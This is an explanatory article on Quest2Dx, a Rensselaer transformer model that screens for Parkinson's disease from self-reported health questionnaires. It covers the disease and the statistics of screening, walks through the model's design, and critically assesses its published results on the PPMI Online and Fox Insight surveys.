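# Quest2Dx, the Rensselaer AI model that screens for Parkinson's disease from health questionnaires

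## What RPI announced and why Parkinson's disease is hard to catch early

Quest2Dx is an AI model that uses a person's answers to long health questionnaires to estimate whether they have Parkinson's disease (PD), a progressive brain disease that causes slowness, stiffness and tremor. Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute (RPI), a university in Troy, New York, announced the model on 4 November 2026, and the journal *Nature Aging* published the research. In the announcement, which Targeted News Service distributed, RPI (2026) said the aim was to improve early screening in primary care, where doctors would use the result to decide whom to refer for early-stage testing.

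The project was already two years old. Diego Machado Reyes, Li Shen, Juergen Hahn and Pingkun Yan described a version of the model in *Quest2Dx* (2024), a short abstract for the annual meeting of the Biomedical Engineering Society in Baltimore. That version learned from a single survey, PPMI Online, which is the web survey arm of the Parkinson's Progression Markers Initiative, a study that the Michael J. Fox Foundation sponsors. The researchers left out questions about declining movement because they wanted the model to work from complaints that can come early.

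In September 2024 the group posted a preprint, a paper released online before journal publication, titled *Language Modeling Screens Parkinson’s Disease with Self-reported Questionnaires*. For this paper, the group added a second survey, Fox Insight, which the Fox Foundation also runs. They also added a harder test, training the model on one questionnaire and testing it on the other, which has different questions. Clinics do not share a standard form, so a model that can handle only the questions it was trained on would need retraining for each new form. The *Nature Aging* paper came two years later.

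Respondents to these surveys reported their own health, and those with PD already knew they had it, whereas RPI's announcement concerns patients who do not know. Many conclusions about Quest2Dx therefore depend on how well results from people who know they have PD apply to those who don't, which in turn depends on how the disease develops and how doctors recognise it.

### The disease and its diagnosis

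The substantia nigra, a small region deep in the brain, holds nerve cells that make dopamine, a chemical messenger. Other brain regions need dopamine to start a movement and to set its size and speed. In PD, these cells die over many years, while the protein alpha-synuclein misfolds and clumps inside nerve cells there and elsewhere. Most cases have no known cause and the disease has no known cure, according to the University of Vermont's *New Tool Can Better Diagnose Parkinson’s Disease*. The standard drug, levodopa, which the brain converts into dopamine, eases symptoms but does not stop the loss of cells. Risk rises with age. In the German National Cohort (NAKO), a long-term population health study, participants with PD were older on average than the others and more often men.

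The brain can lose many of these cells before anyone sees a change, because the remaining ones compensate. Doctors typically diagnose PD after the age of 55, and by the time movement symptoms appear the disease has already affected a large proportion of the critical cells, according to LabMedica's *Newly-Identified Parkinson’s Biomarkers to Enable Early Diagnosis Via Blood Tests* (2026). Machado Reyes and colleagues go further, saying that doctors typically do not diagnose PD until its intermediate or late stages. That is a fair description of the cell loss, but it fits less well with how neurologists grade patients, since many people have only mild symptoms at diagnosis, often on one side of the body.

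Neurologists diagnose Parkinson's mainly through a physical examination. They ask the patient to tap finger and thumb together and look for taps that grow slower and smaller, then bend the patient's arm to feel for stiffness and check whether a resting hand shakes. The diagnosis requires slowness along with stiffness or a resting tremor, and a clear improvement on levodopa supports it. Scans and laboratory tests can add evidence, but assessment by an expert remains the gold standard, as NR Times' *Large dataset could help AI detect Parkinson’s disease remotely* (2026) notes. An ordinary diagnosis depends on motor symptoms but not on invasive procedures, although the 2024 preprint describes current methods as dependent on both. Doctors and researchers use invasive steps such as drawing spinal fluid when they look for biological confirmation.

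Even experts sometimes misdiagnose PD. Several other diseases cause the same slowness and stiffness, which neurologists call parkinsonism. In *Chronological Diagnostic Algorithm Predicting Neuropathology in Parkinsonism*, Dickson (2026) lists atypical presentations, overlapping syndromes and the presence of more than one disease in the same brain as reasons these diseases are hard to tell apart during life. Only an examination of brain tissue after death can confirm the diagnosis. The University of Vermont researchers are working on an algorithm to help general neurologists distinguish PD from similar diseases, a task that is even harder for family doctors. Misdiagnosis also limits any AI model in this field, because the model learns from people labelled as having PD or not, and some of those labels are wrong.

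### The years before the movement signs

PD also causes non-motor symptoms, which don't involve movement, including loss of smell, constipation, low mood, and acting out dreams. The brainstem normally paralyses the body during dreaming sleep. When that mechanism fails, the sleeper shouts, kicks or punches along with the dream. Some non-motor symptoms can appear long before movement problems. Constipation and acting out dreams can start ten years or more before diagnosis, and loss of smell often starts several years before. The timing varies widely between people, and many patients never have all of these symptoms.

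During this stage, which researchers call prodromal PD, the disease has begun but a doctor cannot yet diagnose it from movement signs. One influential explanation is that alpha-synuclein clumps form early in the gut's nerves, the brain's smell centres and the lower brainstem, and reach the substantia nigra only later. This would explain why a bowel complaint or a sleep problem can appear years before a tremor. The explanation does not fit every patient, and some researchers think the disease starts in different places in different people.

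The boundary between the stages is also unclear. Subtle changes in movement, sleep and daily activity may begin years before a person seeks or receives a diagnosis, and well before a clinical examination would detect them, according to *Identifying Early Signs of Parkinson's*, an explainer from AI-PROGNOSIS, an EU-funded research project. In *A proposed cholinergic phenotype of Parkinson's disease*, Antonini (2026) reviewed evidence of varying degrees of cognitive impairment in the prodromal stage and proposed a possible subtype that combines late onset with poor smell, constipation, low body weight, frailty and trouble with walking. The subtype still needs validation. If it is confirmed, a search for one typical early profile of PD will miss some patients, and a method that weighs many answers together will have an advantage over a short checklist.

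None of these symptoms is specific to PD. Constipation, poor sleep and low mood are all common at 65, and most people who report any of these symptoms will never develop the disease. To account for this, the International Parkinson and Movement Disorder Society (MDS), the main professional body in the field, has research criteria for estimating a person's likelihood of prodromal PD. The calculation starts with the likelihood at the person's age, then multiplies the odds up or down for each risk factor, symptom and test result.

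In a made-up but plausible example, 2 people in 100 at a given age have prodromal PD, so the odds are 2 to 98. Loss of smell multiplies the odds by four and constipation by two, so a person with both has odds of 16 to 98, or a probability of about 14%. That is seven times the starting figure, but far short of the 80% that the MDS criteria require for "probable" prodromal PD. The calculation also assumes that the symptoms are independent, which is only roughly true. Virameteekul, Hadjidimitriou and colleagues call the performance of the criteria suboptimal in *An artificial intelligence-based model to predict Parkinson's disease risk*, a study protocol for the 2026 congress of the MDS, and give that as part of the reason to try AI models.

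A family doctor faces the same problem with less information. For example, a 62-year-old man asks for a laxative one year and tells a different doctor three years later that he sleeps badly. He doesn't mention his sense of smell because it faded too slowly for him to notice. His wife knows that he punches the air at night, but she isn't at the appointment. Each symptom has a more likely explanation than PD, and nobody sees them all together. Machado Reyes and colleagues attribute late diagnosis mainly to the subtlety of the early symptoms and primary-care doctors' failure to recognise them. They add that primary-care reports tend to focus on motor symptoms, so a model trained on them will mostly learn the later signs.

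A questionnaire has an advantage here because everyone answers the same questions in one sitting, including some about things patients would not think to mention. Still, most people with these symptoms do not have PD.

### Screening and diagnosis

Screening means testing people who have no diagnosis to decide who should have a fuller examination. A diagnosis is the conclusion of that examination. Some false alarms are acceptable in screening if the next step is safe and easy to arrange, but a wrong diagnosis can put a person on years of unnecessary medication.

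Developers of other AI tools for PD also distinguish screening from diagnosis. Computer scientists at the University of Rochester built a web-based test that analyses speech. In the university's *Can Amazon Alexa or Google Home help detect Parkinson’s?*, researcher Ehsan Hoque suggests that such tools could help people work out whether they need further care. Parkinson’s News Today's *AI speech analysis detects subtle signs of Parkinson’s* reports that the team does not mean the test to replace a clinical diagnosis.

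In the abstract of its 2024 preprint, the group wrote about both low-cost, non-invasive "PD diagnosis" and a path toward screening in primary care. In its 2026 announcement of Quest2Dx, RPI wrote only about screening and referral, which is more defensible because answers about sleep and mood cannot replace the examination that defines the disease.

*Identifying individuals at-risk of developing Parkinson's disease using a population-based recruitment strategy* describes a study in the German city of Kassel that screens people in stages. The researchers began with an online survey of risk factors and prodromal symptoms, which only had to narrow down who should be tested further. It covered family history, medication, and exposure to pesticides and solvents, and it included standard questionnaires on depression and non-motor symptoms. The researchers then asked selected respondents to take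 a smell test remotely. After that, they invited both high-risk and some low-risk people to the clinic. Including low-risk people makes it possible to see how many cases the survey missed. The researchers plan to follow up the high-risk group.

False alarms still do harm, because they tell people without Parkinson's that they may have an incurable disease and take up specialists' limited time. NR Times notes that in-person assessment is also hard to arrange for people who live far from specialist centres. The benefit of early diagnosis is less certain than it may sound. Machado Reyes and colleagues argue that patients diagnosed late miss the chance of early intervention. An earlier diagnosis can bring earlier relief of symptoms, time to plan, and a place in a trial of a new drug, but it would help much more if doctors had a treatment that slowed the disease.

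### Measuring a screening test

Sensitivity and specificity describe how often a test is right. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test flags. A test that flags 90 of 100 people with PD has a sensitivity of 90%. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the test clears. A test that clears 80 of 100 people without PD has a specificity of 80%.

A model such as Quest2Dx produces a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a score counts as positive. Lowering the threshold generally raises sensitivity but reduces specificity. For example, suppose three people with PD score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two people without it score 0.5 and 0.2. With a threshold of 0.6, the model flags two of the three patients and clears both healthy people, so sensitivity is 67% and specificity is 100%. With a threshold of 0.3, it flags all three patients but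 also one of the healthy people, so sensitivity is 100% and specificity is 50%.

To summarize a test's performance without choosing a threshold, researchers often use the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots sensitivity against the share of healthy people whom the test wrongly flags, at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the chance that the model scores a random person with the disease above a random person without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The five people above form six pairs of one patient and one healthy person, and the patient has the higher score in five of those pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. The main results for Quest2Dx in the 2024 preprint are AUROCs above 0.97 on both surveys.

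The figure that matters most to someone with a positive result is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who really have the disease. It depends on how common the disease is among the people tested (its prevalence):

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Among 200 people, half of whom have PD, a test with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity flags 90 patients and 20 healthy people, so 82% of the flagged people have the disease (the positive predictive value). Among 1,000 people, 10 of whom have PD, the same test flags 9 patients and 198 healthy people, and the positive predictive value drops to about 4%. The AUROC is the same for both groups as long as the patients and the healthy people are similar in each, so a doctor can't tell from a high AUROC alone how likely someone who tests positive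 is to have PD.

News reports often give accuracy instead, which is the share of all people whom a test sorts correctly. Parkinson's News Today, for example, puts the Rochester speech test's accuracy at nearly 86%. Accuracy also depends on what share of the people tested have the disease. A test that cleared everybody in the group of 1,000 would be 99% accurate but would find no patients.

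## How Quest2Dx turns questionnaire answers into a score

People skip questions on health questionnaires, and each study or clinic asks different ones. Diego Machado Reyes and his colleagues designed Quest2Dx to handle both problems. They described the design in the 2024 abstract *Quest2Dx*, two years before the journal version, so some details may have changed since.

### Skipped questions

People skip questions because they are embarrassed, the question doesn't seem to apply to them, or they are tired from a long survey. Most conventional models can't handle missing answers. Logistic regression, for instance, multiplies each answer by a weight and adds up the results, so it can't use a blank. Researchers therefore usually drop respondents who skipped questions or fill in the missing answers.

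Dropping respondents who skip questions can shrink a dataset quickly. If each question were skipped by 2% of people, independently of the others, only 0.98¹³¹ of respondents, or about 7%, would answer all 131 questions in the 2024 version of Quest2Dx. In practice the same people tend to skip many questions, so the loss would be smaller. But people who finish the questionnaire may also differ from those who give up, especially in a disease that causes fatigue and makes typing difficult. Doctors also can't exclude patients who leave questions blank.

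The simplest way to fill in a missing answer is to use the most common one for that question. This keeps every respondent but invents data. If most people say they are never constipated, a woman who skips the question out of embarrassment is recorded as never constipated, and the model can't distinguish her invented answer from a real one. More elaborate methods predict the missing answer from the person's other answers. These guesses are usually better, but the model still treats them as real answers.

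Researchers can also limit how much data may be missing and fill in the remaining gaps. Machado Reyes and colleagues compared limits of 20% and 50%. The higher limit keeps more people in the data, but more of their answers have to be filled in, which adds noise.

Some conventional models can also handle missing answers without either remedy. XGBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees, learns which branch to follow when an answer is missing. The group compared Quest2Dx with XGBoost and other models, and Quest2Dx did better than XGBoost. The second problem is harder for conventional models.

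### Different questionnaires

A conventional model represents each question only as a column in a table. If column 17 holds the answers about constipation, the model learns a weight for column 17 but nothing about what the column means. On another clinic's form, column 17 might be about exercise. Someone would have to match the two forms by hand, and the model couldn't use any question without a counterpart.

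The group had already faced a version of this problem with genetic data. In *Genomics transformer for diagnosing Parkinson's disease*, Machado Reyes, Kim and colleagues (2022) tried to distinguish people with PD from healthy people by their genetic variants, which are single-letter differences in DNA. They selected the 61 most useful variants in one dataset of 510 people and the 58 most useful in another of 1,068 people, but only 13 variants appeared in both. They used only those 13 so that they could compare models on the same inputs.

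That genomics model was the forerunner of Quest2Dx. Both are transformers, neural networks that compare every item of their input with every other item. The group chose a transformer for genetics because many variants contribute to PD and their effects may depend on one another, which is hard to capture with simpler methods. The same reasoning applies to symptoms. Constipation alone is weak evidence of PD, but it may be stronger evidence in someone who has also lost their sense of smell.

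### The design, step by step

Quest2Dx first turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. Surveys usually store answers as codes, such as 1 for "never" and 4 for "always". Treating these codes as quantities implies that 4 is twice as much as 2, which may be false, and it makes no sense if 5 stands for "don't know". Quest2Dx instead looks up a separate embedding for each code. It has to learn from the data that "often" lies between "sometimes" and "always", but it starts with no built-in distances between the answers.

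Quest2Dx needs the question to interpret an answer, so it uses off-the-shelf BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, to turn the wording of each question into an embedding. Google trained BERT to fill in missing words in a large body of text, using the words on both sides of each gap. Through this training, BERT learned to represent words based on the contexts in which they appear.

BERT's standard version represents a text with 768 numbers, called an embedding, and can read at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time. In *DS@GT eRisk 2024* (2024), a team used it for nearly the reverse of Quest2Dx's task, predicting people's answers to an eating-disorder questionnaire from their social media posts. The team had to split long post histories into chunks to fit the limit, but survey questions are short enough to fit whole. The team also suspected that 768 numbers might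 be too many, and trained its models on both full and shortened embeddings.

The transformer also uses the wording to match each answer to its question. A transformer processes all its inputs at once and doesn't by itself register their order, as *A Comparative Evaluation Of Transformer Models For De-Identification Of Clinical Text Data* (2022) explains. Language models therefore add a code for each word's position. Position is less useful in a questionnaire, because the question about sleep may come third on one form and fortieth on another. An embedding of the question's wording doesn't depend on where the question appears.

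When a person skips a question, Quest2Dx uses a missing-answer token instead of filling in a made-up answer. The token is also an embedding, and the model learns its values during training just as it does for "never" or "often". The abstract describes the token as novel, although statisticians have long treated "missing" as another category of answer. The researchers still removed any question that more than half of the respondents had left blank. If people with PD skip certain questions more often than others do, the model can learn to treat a skipped question as a sign of PD.

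Quest2Dx then adds one more item, the class token, which corresponds to no question. It collects information from all the other items to form a summary of the person's answers. The genomics model had no class token. It joined the final embeddings of all the variants end to end and passed the resulting list to its last layers, which could accept only a list of that exact length. A class token has the same length whether the questionnaire has 30 questions or 131, so the last layer can stay the same when the questionnaire changes.

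The items exchange information through attention, the operation at the centre of every transformer:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ ÷ √dₖ) V

The model computes three shorter lists of numbers from each item by multiplying its embedding by three tables of learned weights:

- **Q** holds the queries. An item's query determines which other items will contribute to its update.
- **K** holds the keys, which the model compares with the queries. The ᵀ means that the model turns the table of keys on its side so that it can multiply every query by every key. Each product is large when a query and a key match well.
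- **dₖ** is the number of entries in each key. Products of long lists tend to be large, and dividing by the square root of dₖ keeps them in a workable range.
- **softmax** turns the results for each query into positive weights that add up to 1. It raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each result, then divides by the total.
- **V** holds the values, the information that each item passes on. The output for an item is the average of all the values, using those weights.

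With 131 questions and a class token, the model computes 132 × 132 = 17,424 weights each time it applies the formula. The genomics model used the standard transformer arrangement. It applied the formula several times in parallel, in "heads" with separate learned weights, so that each could pick up different relationships. It then passed each item through a small ordinary network and repeated the process in further layers, adding each layer's input back to its output to preserve earlier information.

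A final layer turns the class token into the score. The usual formula, which *Attention-Based Deep Learning for Early Parkinson's Disease Detection with Tabular Biomedical Data* (2026) gives for another Parkinson's model, is:

score = σ(W × h + b)

Here h is the final embedding of the summary, W is a list of learned weights, and b is a learned constant. The sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ), maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

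Training sets all the learned numbers. The model starts with random ones, scores people whose diagnosis the researchers already have, and adjusts the numbers a little at a time to reduce its errors. One difficulty is that the two groups may differ in size. One of the genomics datasets had 349 people with PD and 161 without, so a model could have done fairly well by favouring the larger group. For that model, the group measured error with a formula known as focal loss:

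loss = −α(1 − p)^γ × log(p)

In this formula, p is the probability that the model gave to the correct group. The factor α can give more weight to the smaller group, and γ reduces the influence of easy cases so that training concentrates on people who are harder to classify. If γ is 2, the formula multiplies the ordinary error by 0.01 when p is 0.9 and by 0.25 when p is 0.5. PPMI Online also has more people with PD than without, so Quest2Dx's training had to deal with the same imbalance, though the 2024 abstract does not specify how.

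### An example with three questions

Suppose a woman fills in a form with only three questions. She reports that she often has trouble smelling things, skips the question about constipation, and says she never feels low. In this invented model, each item has two numbers, a key from the wording of the question and a value from the answer. In the real model, each embedding has many more numbers, and each key and value can draw on both the question and the answer.

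The class token has a query of 2. Each key is a single number, so dₖ is 1 and the division changes nothing. Multiplying the query by the three keys gives 2, 1 and 0, and softmax turns these into the weights in the last column. For simplicity, the class token here attends only to the three questions, not itself.

| Question | Answer | Key | Value | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trouble smelling | Often | 1 | 2 | 0.665 |
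| Constipation | Skipped | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.245 |
| Low mood | Never | 0 | −1 | 0.090 |

The value of 0.5 for constipation comes from the missing-answer token. The weighted average of the values is 0.665 × 2 + 0.245 × 0.5 + 0.090 × (−1), or about 1.36. If the final layer has a weight of 1.5 and a constant of −1, the result before the sigmoid is 1.5 × 1.36 − 1 = 1.04, and the sigmoid turns that into a score of 0.74.

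If she had answered "often" to the constipation question, its value would have been 2 and her score 0.83. If she had answered "never", its value would have been −1 and her score 0.62. With the missing-answer token, her score falls between the two. If the researchers had filled the gap with the most common answer, "never", she would also have scored 0.62, and a threshold of 0.7 would have made her result negative instead of positive. If they had excluded everyone with a missing answer, she would have had no score.

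A score of 0.74 doesn't mean a 74% chance of having Parkinson's, because the model was trained on a group in which most people had the disease, and very few people in an ordinary waiting room do.

### How the model can accept a reworded question

Suppose a different clinic asks, "Do you have difficulty noticing odours?" A conventional model has no weight for this question, even though it is about the same symptom. Quest2Dx can pass the new wording through BERT without anyone matching the questions by hand or retraining the model. If BERT represents the two questions with similar numbers, the rest of the network will process them similarly. If the key for the new wording is 0.9 instead of 1, the weight on smell falls slightly, to 0.619, and the woman's score changes from 0.74 to 0.71.

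*Evaluating the Construct Validity of Text Embeddings with Application to Survey Questions* (Fang, 2022) describes two earlier projects that used the meaning of survey questions in similar ways. Vu and colleagues used BERT to encode people's social media posts and the questions of a personality test, which moderately improved predictions of how people would answer questions the model had not seen. Pellegrini and colleagues used an older method to encode the questions of nine psychiatric questionnaires. They multiplied each question's embedding by the patient's numerical answer to build a profile of that patient, and used the profiles to classify psychiatric disorders.

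Pellegrini and colleagues' approach is the closer precedent for Quest2Dx, but multiplying by the answer works only if higher numbers always mean worse symptoms. Quest2Dx avoids that assumption within one questionnaire by using separate embeddings for answers. Differences between questionnaires can still cause errors, because the 2024 design passes only the questions through BERT and leaves the answers as codes. If 4 means "always" on one form and "never" on another, the model will misread the second form unless someone first makes the codes consistent.

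Questions with opposite meanings also cause trouble, because BERT often gives a sentence and its negation similar embeddings. "I have trouble smelling things" and "I have no trouble smelling things" share nearly all their words, but answering "often" is a warning sign for the first and reassuring for the second. Everyday language can also mislead the model, since a question about acting out dreams may resemble one about pursuing ambitions more than one about kicking in bed. BERT's original training did not teach it to place whole sentences with the same meaning close together. The later layers of Quest2Dx can correct for some of this, but only for kinds of wording that appear in the training data.

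The best evidence that the method works is the cross-questionnaire test between PPMI Online and Fox Insight. *Language Modeling Screens Parkinson's Disease with Self-reported Questionnaires* reports that the model still separated the two groups well, though not as well as on the survey it had learned from. Some loss is expected because the surveys differ in topics as well as wording. BERT can connect two ways of asking about smell, but it can't supply the missing information if the new form doesn't ask about smell.

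A more radical way to free a model from fixed columns is to write out a person's whole record as text and give it to a general-purpose language model. Shin, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Prompting and Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Parkinson Disease Diagnosis*, using clinical data from the Parkinson's Progression Markers Initiative to compare several large language models with traditional machine learning. Such a model can read the answers as well as the questions, so the answers don't need to be coded as consistently. But its output can change with the wording of the instructions, and sometimes from one run to the next. Quest2Dx uses a language model only to encode the questions and trains a separate network to classify the responses. Once trained, such a network normally gives the same score for the same answers.

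### Ranking the questions

A doctor who receives a high score will want to know which answers produced it. *Language Modeling Screens Parkinson's Disease with Self-reported Questionnaires* reports that Quest2Dx identified key predictors among the questions, and credits the language-modelling approach with making the model easier to interpret. The preprint's abstract does not name the ranking method, but there are two natural candidates.

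One way is to use the attention weights. The group did this in its genomics project, where Machado Reyes and colleagues mapped which pairs of variants the model connected most strongly. They then checked whether the genes involved belonged to biological pathways with a plausible role in PD, and reported that the pathways supported the connections. For a questionnaire, researchers could average the class token's weight on each question over many people, or look for pairs of questions the model tends to connect, such as smell and constipation.

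Attention weights are easy to obtain, but they measure how much an item contributes to the mixture, not how it changes the score. In the example, the woman skipped the question about constipation, yet it has a weight of 0.245, nearly three times that of low mood. An item can also have a large weight and a value close to zero, which pulls the average toward zero whatever the other answers are. With several heads and layers, the weights are even harder to interpret, because after the first layer each item contains information from all the others.

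The other candidate method is to remove an answer and see how much the score changes. This is easy to do in Quest2Dx because the missing-answer token can replace any answer. If the woman had also skipped the question about smell, her score would have dropped from 0.74 to 0.39. If she had answered the smell question but skipped the one about mood, her score would have risen only to 0.78. Her answer about smell therefore affects her score far more than her answer about mood. Repeating this for every respondent and averaging the size of the changes for each question would give a ranking of all the questions.

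This method can underrate questions that overlap. If a survey asks about smell in two ways, removing either answer may barely change the score because the other supplies the same information. Both questions would then rank low, even though removing both would make the score much less accurate. Attention weights have a related problem, since the model may split its weight between the two questions or put nearly all of it on one for no meaningful reason.

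Both kinds of ranking describe the model, not the disease. A question can rank high because the symptom appears early in PD, because drugs that people take after diagnosis cause it, or because patients have learned from their doctors to notice it. The genomics project had less of this problem because a diagnosis doesn't change the variants a person was born with. To find out whether a high-ranking symptom is an early sign, researchers need to record people's answers before diagnosis.

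A ranking could still help shorten the questionnaire, which would matter in a busy clinic. But the researchers would have to test the short version separately, because a transformer can use combinations of answers, and a question that adds little for most people may be decisive for a few.

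## Tests on survey volunteers who already knew their diagnosis

The volunteers in PPMI Online and Fox Insight had already reported whether they had been diagnosed with PD. Tests of Quest2Dx on these surveys therefore measure how well the model predicts that answer from their other answers. How much easier this is than finding undiagnosed PD depends on who joined the surveys and what the surveys asked.

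### Who joined

Any adult can join PPMI Online. A volunteer creates an account, answers a short screening questionnaire, reads a consent form and then fills in questionnaires about medical and family history, daily activities and symptoms, with updates about every three months. Tanner and Marek (2025) describe this procedure in *Parkinson’s Progression Markers Initiative Online Study (PPMI Online Study)* and expect to enrol up to 500,000 people. The online study classifies participants as having PD or not according to whether they have received a diagnosis, and includes no examination to check this.

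The organisers find volunteers through other PD studies, Fox Foundation events and marketing aimed at the PD community. People without PD who respond often have a personal reason, such as a husband with the disease or a parent who died of it. Some probably join because they have noticed symptoms of their own. Quest2Dx's developers call the people without PD "healthy controls", but the survey requires only that they have no diagnosis.

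If 2% of the 12,210 people without PD in the 2024 data were in the prodromal stage, screening ought to find about 244 of them. Training would instead teach the model to give these people low scores, and the test would count flagging them as an error. They are the people the project is meant to help, but there are too few of them to change the AUROC much.

Fox Insight began collecting data in 2017 and recruits partly through social media campaigns and referrals from clinicians. *Fox Insight at 5 years* describes a cohort of 54,000 participants who receive questionnaires every three months. At registration, participants report whether they have a diagnosis of "Parkinson's disease, or Parkinsonism" (Smolensky and colleagues, *Fox Insight collects online, longitudinal patient-reported outcomes and genetic data*), and the survey groups them by their answer. The PD group can therefore include people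 whose doctors have diagnosed one of the similar diseases.

Self-reported diagnosis is still a reasonable label. *Fox Insight: Most Bothersome Symptoms in Early-Stage Parkinson's Disease* cites earlier work in which self-reports correlated with clinicians' diagnoses. But nobody checks the answers as people enter them. In *Lifestyle factors and clinical severity of Parkinson's disease*, an analysis of 35,959 American participants with PD, the highest recorded age was 119 and the highest age at onset was 115. About 90% of the participants were white, so a good result in this survey is weak evidence of how well the model would work for other groups.

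The 2024 conference abstract, *Quest2Dx*, used data from 40,012 PPMI Online respondents, of whom 27,802 had PD. Topics in the 131 questions included lifestyle, mental status and mood. PPMI Online recruits indefinitely, so the *Nature Aging* paper may use a larger sample.

### Comparison with other models

The researchers compared Quest2Dx with five other models on the PPMI Online data:

- A **random forest** combines the votes of many decision trees, each built from a random part of the data.
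- A **support vector machine** looks for the boundary that leaves the widest margin between the two groups.
- **XGBoost** builds its trees one after another, so that each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones.
- A **multilayer perceptron** is a simple neural network in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next.
- The **baseline transformer** has the same basic architecture as Quest2Dx.

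Quest2Dx ranked first in every comparison. The neural networks outperformed the traditional methods, and the transformers did best among the neural networks. The abstract's text gives this order but not how much the models' scores differed, which matters more to a clinic choosing between a transformer and a cheaper, simpler method.

The researchers also compared the missing-answer token with dropping respondents and with filling in the most common answer. The token performed better than filling in the most common answer at both the 20% and 50% limits on missing answers, and Quest2Dx was still the best model at the 50% limit.

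However, none of the models lost much accuracy when the limit rose from 20% to 50%, so missing answers were a smaller obstacle in this dataset than the project's motivation suggests. Long questionnaires have overlapping questions, and a person who skips one question about sleep has usually answered several others. The token may be more useful on a short form, where each missing answer removes more of the information.

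BERT's encoding of the questions is also hard to judge from a single survey. Everyone who answers a given question sees the same wording, so the wording can't help distinguish one respondent from another. A transformer could do as well with an arbitrary label for each question, so the encoding is useful only when the questionnaire changes.

*Language Modeling Screens Parkinson's Disease with Self-reported Questionnaires*, a preprint, reports AUROCs of 0.977 on PPMI Online data and 0.974 on Fox Insight, significantly better than existing methods. With samples this large, though, a difference too small to matter to a doctor could be statistically significant. If the researchers held back a fifth of the 40,012 respondents for testing, a common choice, chance alone would typically move an AUROC of 0.977 by no more than about 0.003 in either direction.

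The samples are too large for the high scores to be due to chance. A systematic difference between the groups could still have inflated the scores, and a larger sample from the same survey wouldn't remove it.

These scores are high, as a comparison with a smartphone study shows. *CheckPD App Smartphone Motor Time-Series Modeling for Parkinson Disease Case-Control Discrimination* (Win, 2026) analysed recordings from 344 people with PD and 335 healthy people, whose status neurologists had confirmed. Participants performed tasks while the phone recorded tremor, balance, walking and finger pinching. The best combination of tasks had an AUROC of 0.913 (95% confidence interval 0.844 to 0.970) among 90 people held back for testing.

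Quest2Dx scored higher using answers about sleep, mood and daily life than the phone app did using the movement signs that define the disease, though the comparison is rough because the two studies tested different people. Questionnaires have an advantage because 131 answers can cover months or years of a person's life, while a phone records a few minutes. But the answers can also reveal that a person has already been diagnosed, unlike a recording of a trembling hand.

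Win concludes that the smartphone results do not establish diagnostic validity or readiness for clinical use, and calls for tests on new patients. Quest2Dx needs at least as much caution because its participants reported their own diagnoses. Win also assigned each person to either training or testing before cutting the recordings into pieces, so no one appeared in both. This also matters for a survey that people answer every three months, because a model could learn to recognise a person from an earlier round. The conference abstract for Quest2Dx counts people, not completed questionnaires, which suggests that each person appeared only once.

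### Moving to a different questionnaire

In the cross-questionnaire test, the most demanding in the preprint, the AUROC fell to 0.920 when the researchers moved the model from PPMI Online to Fox Insight, and to 0.952 when they moved it the other way.

The table below restates these results in more familiar terms. In the fourth column, an error means the model scored a person without PD above a person with it. The last column is an estimate, not a published result, and assumes that both groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width.

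| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC | Errors per 1,000 pairs | Estimated sensitivity at 90% specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPMI Online | PPMI Online | 0.977 | 23 | 94% |
| Fox Insight | PPMI Online | 0.952 | 48 | 86% |
| Fox Insight | Fox Insight | 0.974 | 26 | 93% |
| PPMI Online | Fox Insight | 0.920 | 80 | 76% |

When the model is trained on one survey and tested on the other, its errors about double on PPMI Online and triple on Fox Insight. By the estimate in the last row, a clinic that accepted false alarms in 10% of healthy people would miss about a quarter of people with Parkinson's instead of 7%.

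The AUROC also doesn't show a doctor whether a threshold chosen on one questionnaire will work on another. Suppose the scores of people without PD follow a bell curve, and researchers choose a threshold that clears 90% of them. If a new form raised everyone's score by half a standard deviation, the order of the scores and the AUROC would stay the same, but the old threshold would clear only 78% of people without PD. Each new form would need its own threshold, and setting one requires answers from people whose PD status the clinic already knows.

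Even so, models rarely transfer this well. *Motor, Cognitive, or Corpus?* (2026) trained speech classifiers on German, Spanish or Czech recordings of people with and without PD, then tested them on different speaking tasks from a German study called TREND. Of 540 combinations of model, task and training data, only 9 separated the two groups even moderately, defined as an AUROC and a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) both above 0.6. Those nine responded to illness more generally and did not separate PD from dementia.

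The speech researchers changed the speakers, the recording conditions, the task and often the language. Moving between PPMI Online and Fox Insight changes much less. The two surveys share a sponsor, draw heavily on people with a connection to PD, and rely on self-reported diagnoses. The test therefore gives good evidence that Quest2Dx works with new questions, but much weaker evidence that it works with a new kind of respondent, such as a patient seeing a doctor about a sore knee.

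Some people are probably in both surveys. Tanner and Marek name Fox Insight as one of the places where PPMI Online recruits, and one of their objectives is to link the answers from the two. If the researchers did not remove the shared participants, they tested the model on some of the same people they had trained it on.

Overlap between the people in the Fox Insight test and those in the PPMI Online training data could have raised the AUROC a little, but it could not account for the result. As an extreme case, suppose that 20% of the people in the test had also been in the training data, and that the model made no errors in any pair that included one of them. Only 64% of pairs (0.8 × 0.8) would then consist of two new people. For the overall AUROC to be 0.920, the AUROC among new people would have to be (0.920 − 0.36) ÷ 0.64, or 0.875. The real effect would be much smaller, because the two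 surveys ask different questions and a person's answers change over time.

### Years of living with the disease

Most of the patients in these surveys were well past the stage that screening is meant to find. In *Lifestyle factors and clinical severity of Parkinson’s disease*, the Fox Insight participants with PD had an average age of 65.7 and an average age at onset of 60.4, about five years earlier. Five years after onset, most people take medication, see a neurologist regularly and have changed parts of their lives.

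Machado Reyes and colleagues dealt with part of this problem by removing the questions about motor decline. If the questions about tremor and shuffling had stayed, the model could have scored well just by using the symptoms that doctors use to diagnose Parkinson's.

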